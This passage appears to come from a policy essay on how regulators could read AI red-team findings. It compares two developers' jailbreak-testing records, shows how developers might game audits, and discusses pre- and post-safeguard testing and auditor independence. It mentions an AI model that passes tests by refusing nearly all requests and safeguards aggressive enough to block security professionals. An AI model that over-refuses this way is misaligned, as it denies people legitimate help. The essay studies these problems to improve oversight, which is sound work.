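### Two developers with six findings each

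Suppose testers spend 200 expert hours on each of two models and run the same 1,000 prepared attacks. They find six unrelated weaknesses in each. In both cases, five of the weaknesses give way to public methods and one to a new method, and the danger grades are the same. The two developers would tie on any public leaderboard, but their records are different:

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
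| Findings | 6 | 6 |
| Found before release and accepted, with dated reasons | 4 | 0 |
| Tested for but missed | 1 | 1 |
| Never tested, although the method was public | 0 | 4 |
| New method | 1 | 1 |
| Typical time to repair | 5 days | 40 days |
| Returned in the next release | 0 | 2 |

A developer that repairs everything it finds leaves outsiders no known weakness to rediscover, so Developer D's zero in the second row is not damning on its own. The four public methods it never tried are a much worse sign, and the two weaknesses that returned suggest that it doesn't rerun old attacks before a release.

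Developer C looks better, but the auditor still has to read its reasons for accepting four weaknesses. Suppose repairing three of them would have blocked many harmless security questions, and the developer had measured how many. For the fourth, it recorded only that the launch date was close. In that case, Developer C's testing worked, but its managers made a poor decision about the fourth weakness.

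With five grade 3 failures each, both companies would get a full audit. Developer C's audit could be short and end with a change to how the company approves releases. Developer D needs a new test plan and closer testing of its next model. If Developer D had also stated publicly that it tested its safeguards against all well-known attacks, auditors would find that the statement was false. That could justify a penalty, even though the same number of findings at Developer C would not.

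### How developers could game the procedure

Developers will prepare for any test that can trigger an audit. Some of this preparation is useful, since a model trained to resist known attacks is harder to break with them. It becomes a problem when a developer blocks the exact prompts in the test without fixing the underlying weaknesses.

Testers can detect whether a developer has tuned its safeguards to public attacks by randomly dividing one pool of attacks into public and secret halves. Suppose 200 public attacks succeed 2% of the time and 200 secret ones succeed 12% of the time. If the attacks are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the developer has probably tuned its safeguards to the public half.

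Keeping attacks secret is hard because the developer of a hosted model receives every prompt the testers send. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. That is good security practice, but it means an attack may no longer be secret after its first use. Testers could move used attacks to the public half and write new ones for each round, but this would take a lot of expert time and make results harder to compare. They could instead test a sealed copy that the developer can't observe, but somebody would have to check that it matched the public product.

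A developer could also pass by refusing nearly everything. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted Fable 5 to have guardrails nobody could bypass, a demand that rewards this. The open letter Kahn describes said the model's cyber protections were already so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. Testers should send harmless requests along with the attacks and publish both results. Specialists would have to write realistic harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and would sometimes disagree about which ones are harmless.

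Narrowing the scope of testing is less visible. A developer could offer testers its safest configuration, exclude awkward subjects or define its policy so loosely that little counts as a failure. The regulator should therefore choose the subjects and test the settings that customers actually use. Before release, the developer should file its policy on what to block, which would have prevented most of the argument over whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed. These requirements would remove some flexibility, which matters because a regulator may choose subjects badly and a developer may have good reasons to change its policy after launch. Recording the date and reason for each policy change would mostly solve the second problem.

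The most damaging response would be for developers to stop recording known weaknesses. A log entry that describes a weakness can help a regulator punish the company or a victim sue it, so lawyers may advise staff to discuss weaknesses only in conversation. The procedure relies on those entries to distinguish Developer C from Developer D. Harsh reactions to findings add to this incentive. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the Fable 5 directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

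Regulators could treat missing records as if the developer had never looked, so that developers are better off recording a weakness than leaving it out. They could also promise not to penalise a company merely for recording a weakness and accepting it for stated reasons. The NRC's new rules, which give operators credit for White findings they identify themselves, have a similar purpose. The promise would be risky if it also protected companies from lawsuits, because people harmed by a reckless decision would lose their best evidence. It should therefore cover only regulatory penalties for keeping the record and leave companies liable for the harm.

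Developers might also write records after the fact, or fill their logs with thousands of trivial tests. Depositing a time-stamped copy of the logs with an outside body before each release would take little effort and make backdating difficult. Trivial tests are harder to prevent, because an auditor would have to rerun a sample and judge whether the attacks were any good.

### Results before and after safeguards

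Developers could make these audits easier by publishing safety results from before and after they add safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI article, makes much the same case for this as Bowen and colleagues. A model may seem safe only because it can't yet do anything dangerous, and then nobody knows whether its safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

The article illustrates the difference with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered between 70% and 75% of questions on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would not have shown this gap. The researchers didn't have the models without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute.

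This kind of comparison could have settled much of the argument about Fable 5. Testers could have given the same set of hacking tasks to Mythos 5, to Fable 5 with its safeguards working, and to Fable 5 with Amazon's bypass. If the bypass had raised Fable 5's score only slightly, Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow would have been convincing, but if it had raised the score close to Mythos 5's, the government would have been right to worry. OpenAI published a similar comparison for its own best jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

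Publishing both sets of results is risky. Attackers could use precise scores to choose which model is most worth breaking, and testers need access to a version without safeguards, which would be dangerous if stolen. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore accepts a lower minimum, in which companies disclose only whether a model exceeds a preset danger threshold. It also recommends giving government AI security institutes access to the unprotected model under strict security. Auditors could then see exact figures that aren't public.

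### Who would do the audits

Some of the companies that would undergo outside scrutiny now support it. Two days before the suspension, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, similar to the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

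The procedure for reading red-team findings needs both testing and auditing because they would provide different evidence. An auditor with access to the logs can find out whether the developer knew about a vulnerability, but may not notice that the logged attacks were weak unless someone with the right skills tries better ones.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement, so Illinois will require audits before California does.

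The draft's audits would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, so a developer whose protocol didn't mention public jailbreaks could have ignored them and still passed. Auditors would also need a common minimum standard, such as FAR.AI's for attacks that are readily accessible to the public, and would need to run their own tests to check whether developers meet it.

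Auditors will be hard to keep independent because the field is so small. Many of the people best qualified to judge a developer's red-teaming already do red-teaming for developers, and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to judge leniently. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also bar anyone who helped build or repair a model's safeguards from auditing them. AISI, which helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds, would then have to use separate teams or leave the auditing to others. Either choice would leave fewer experts for each job.
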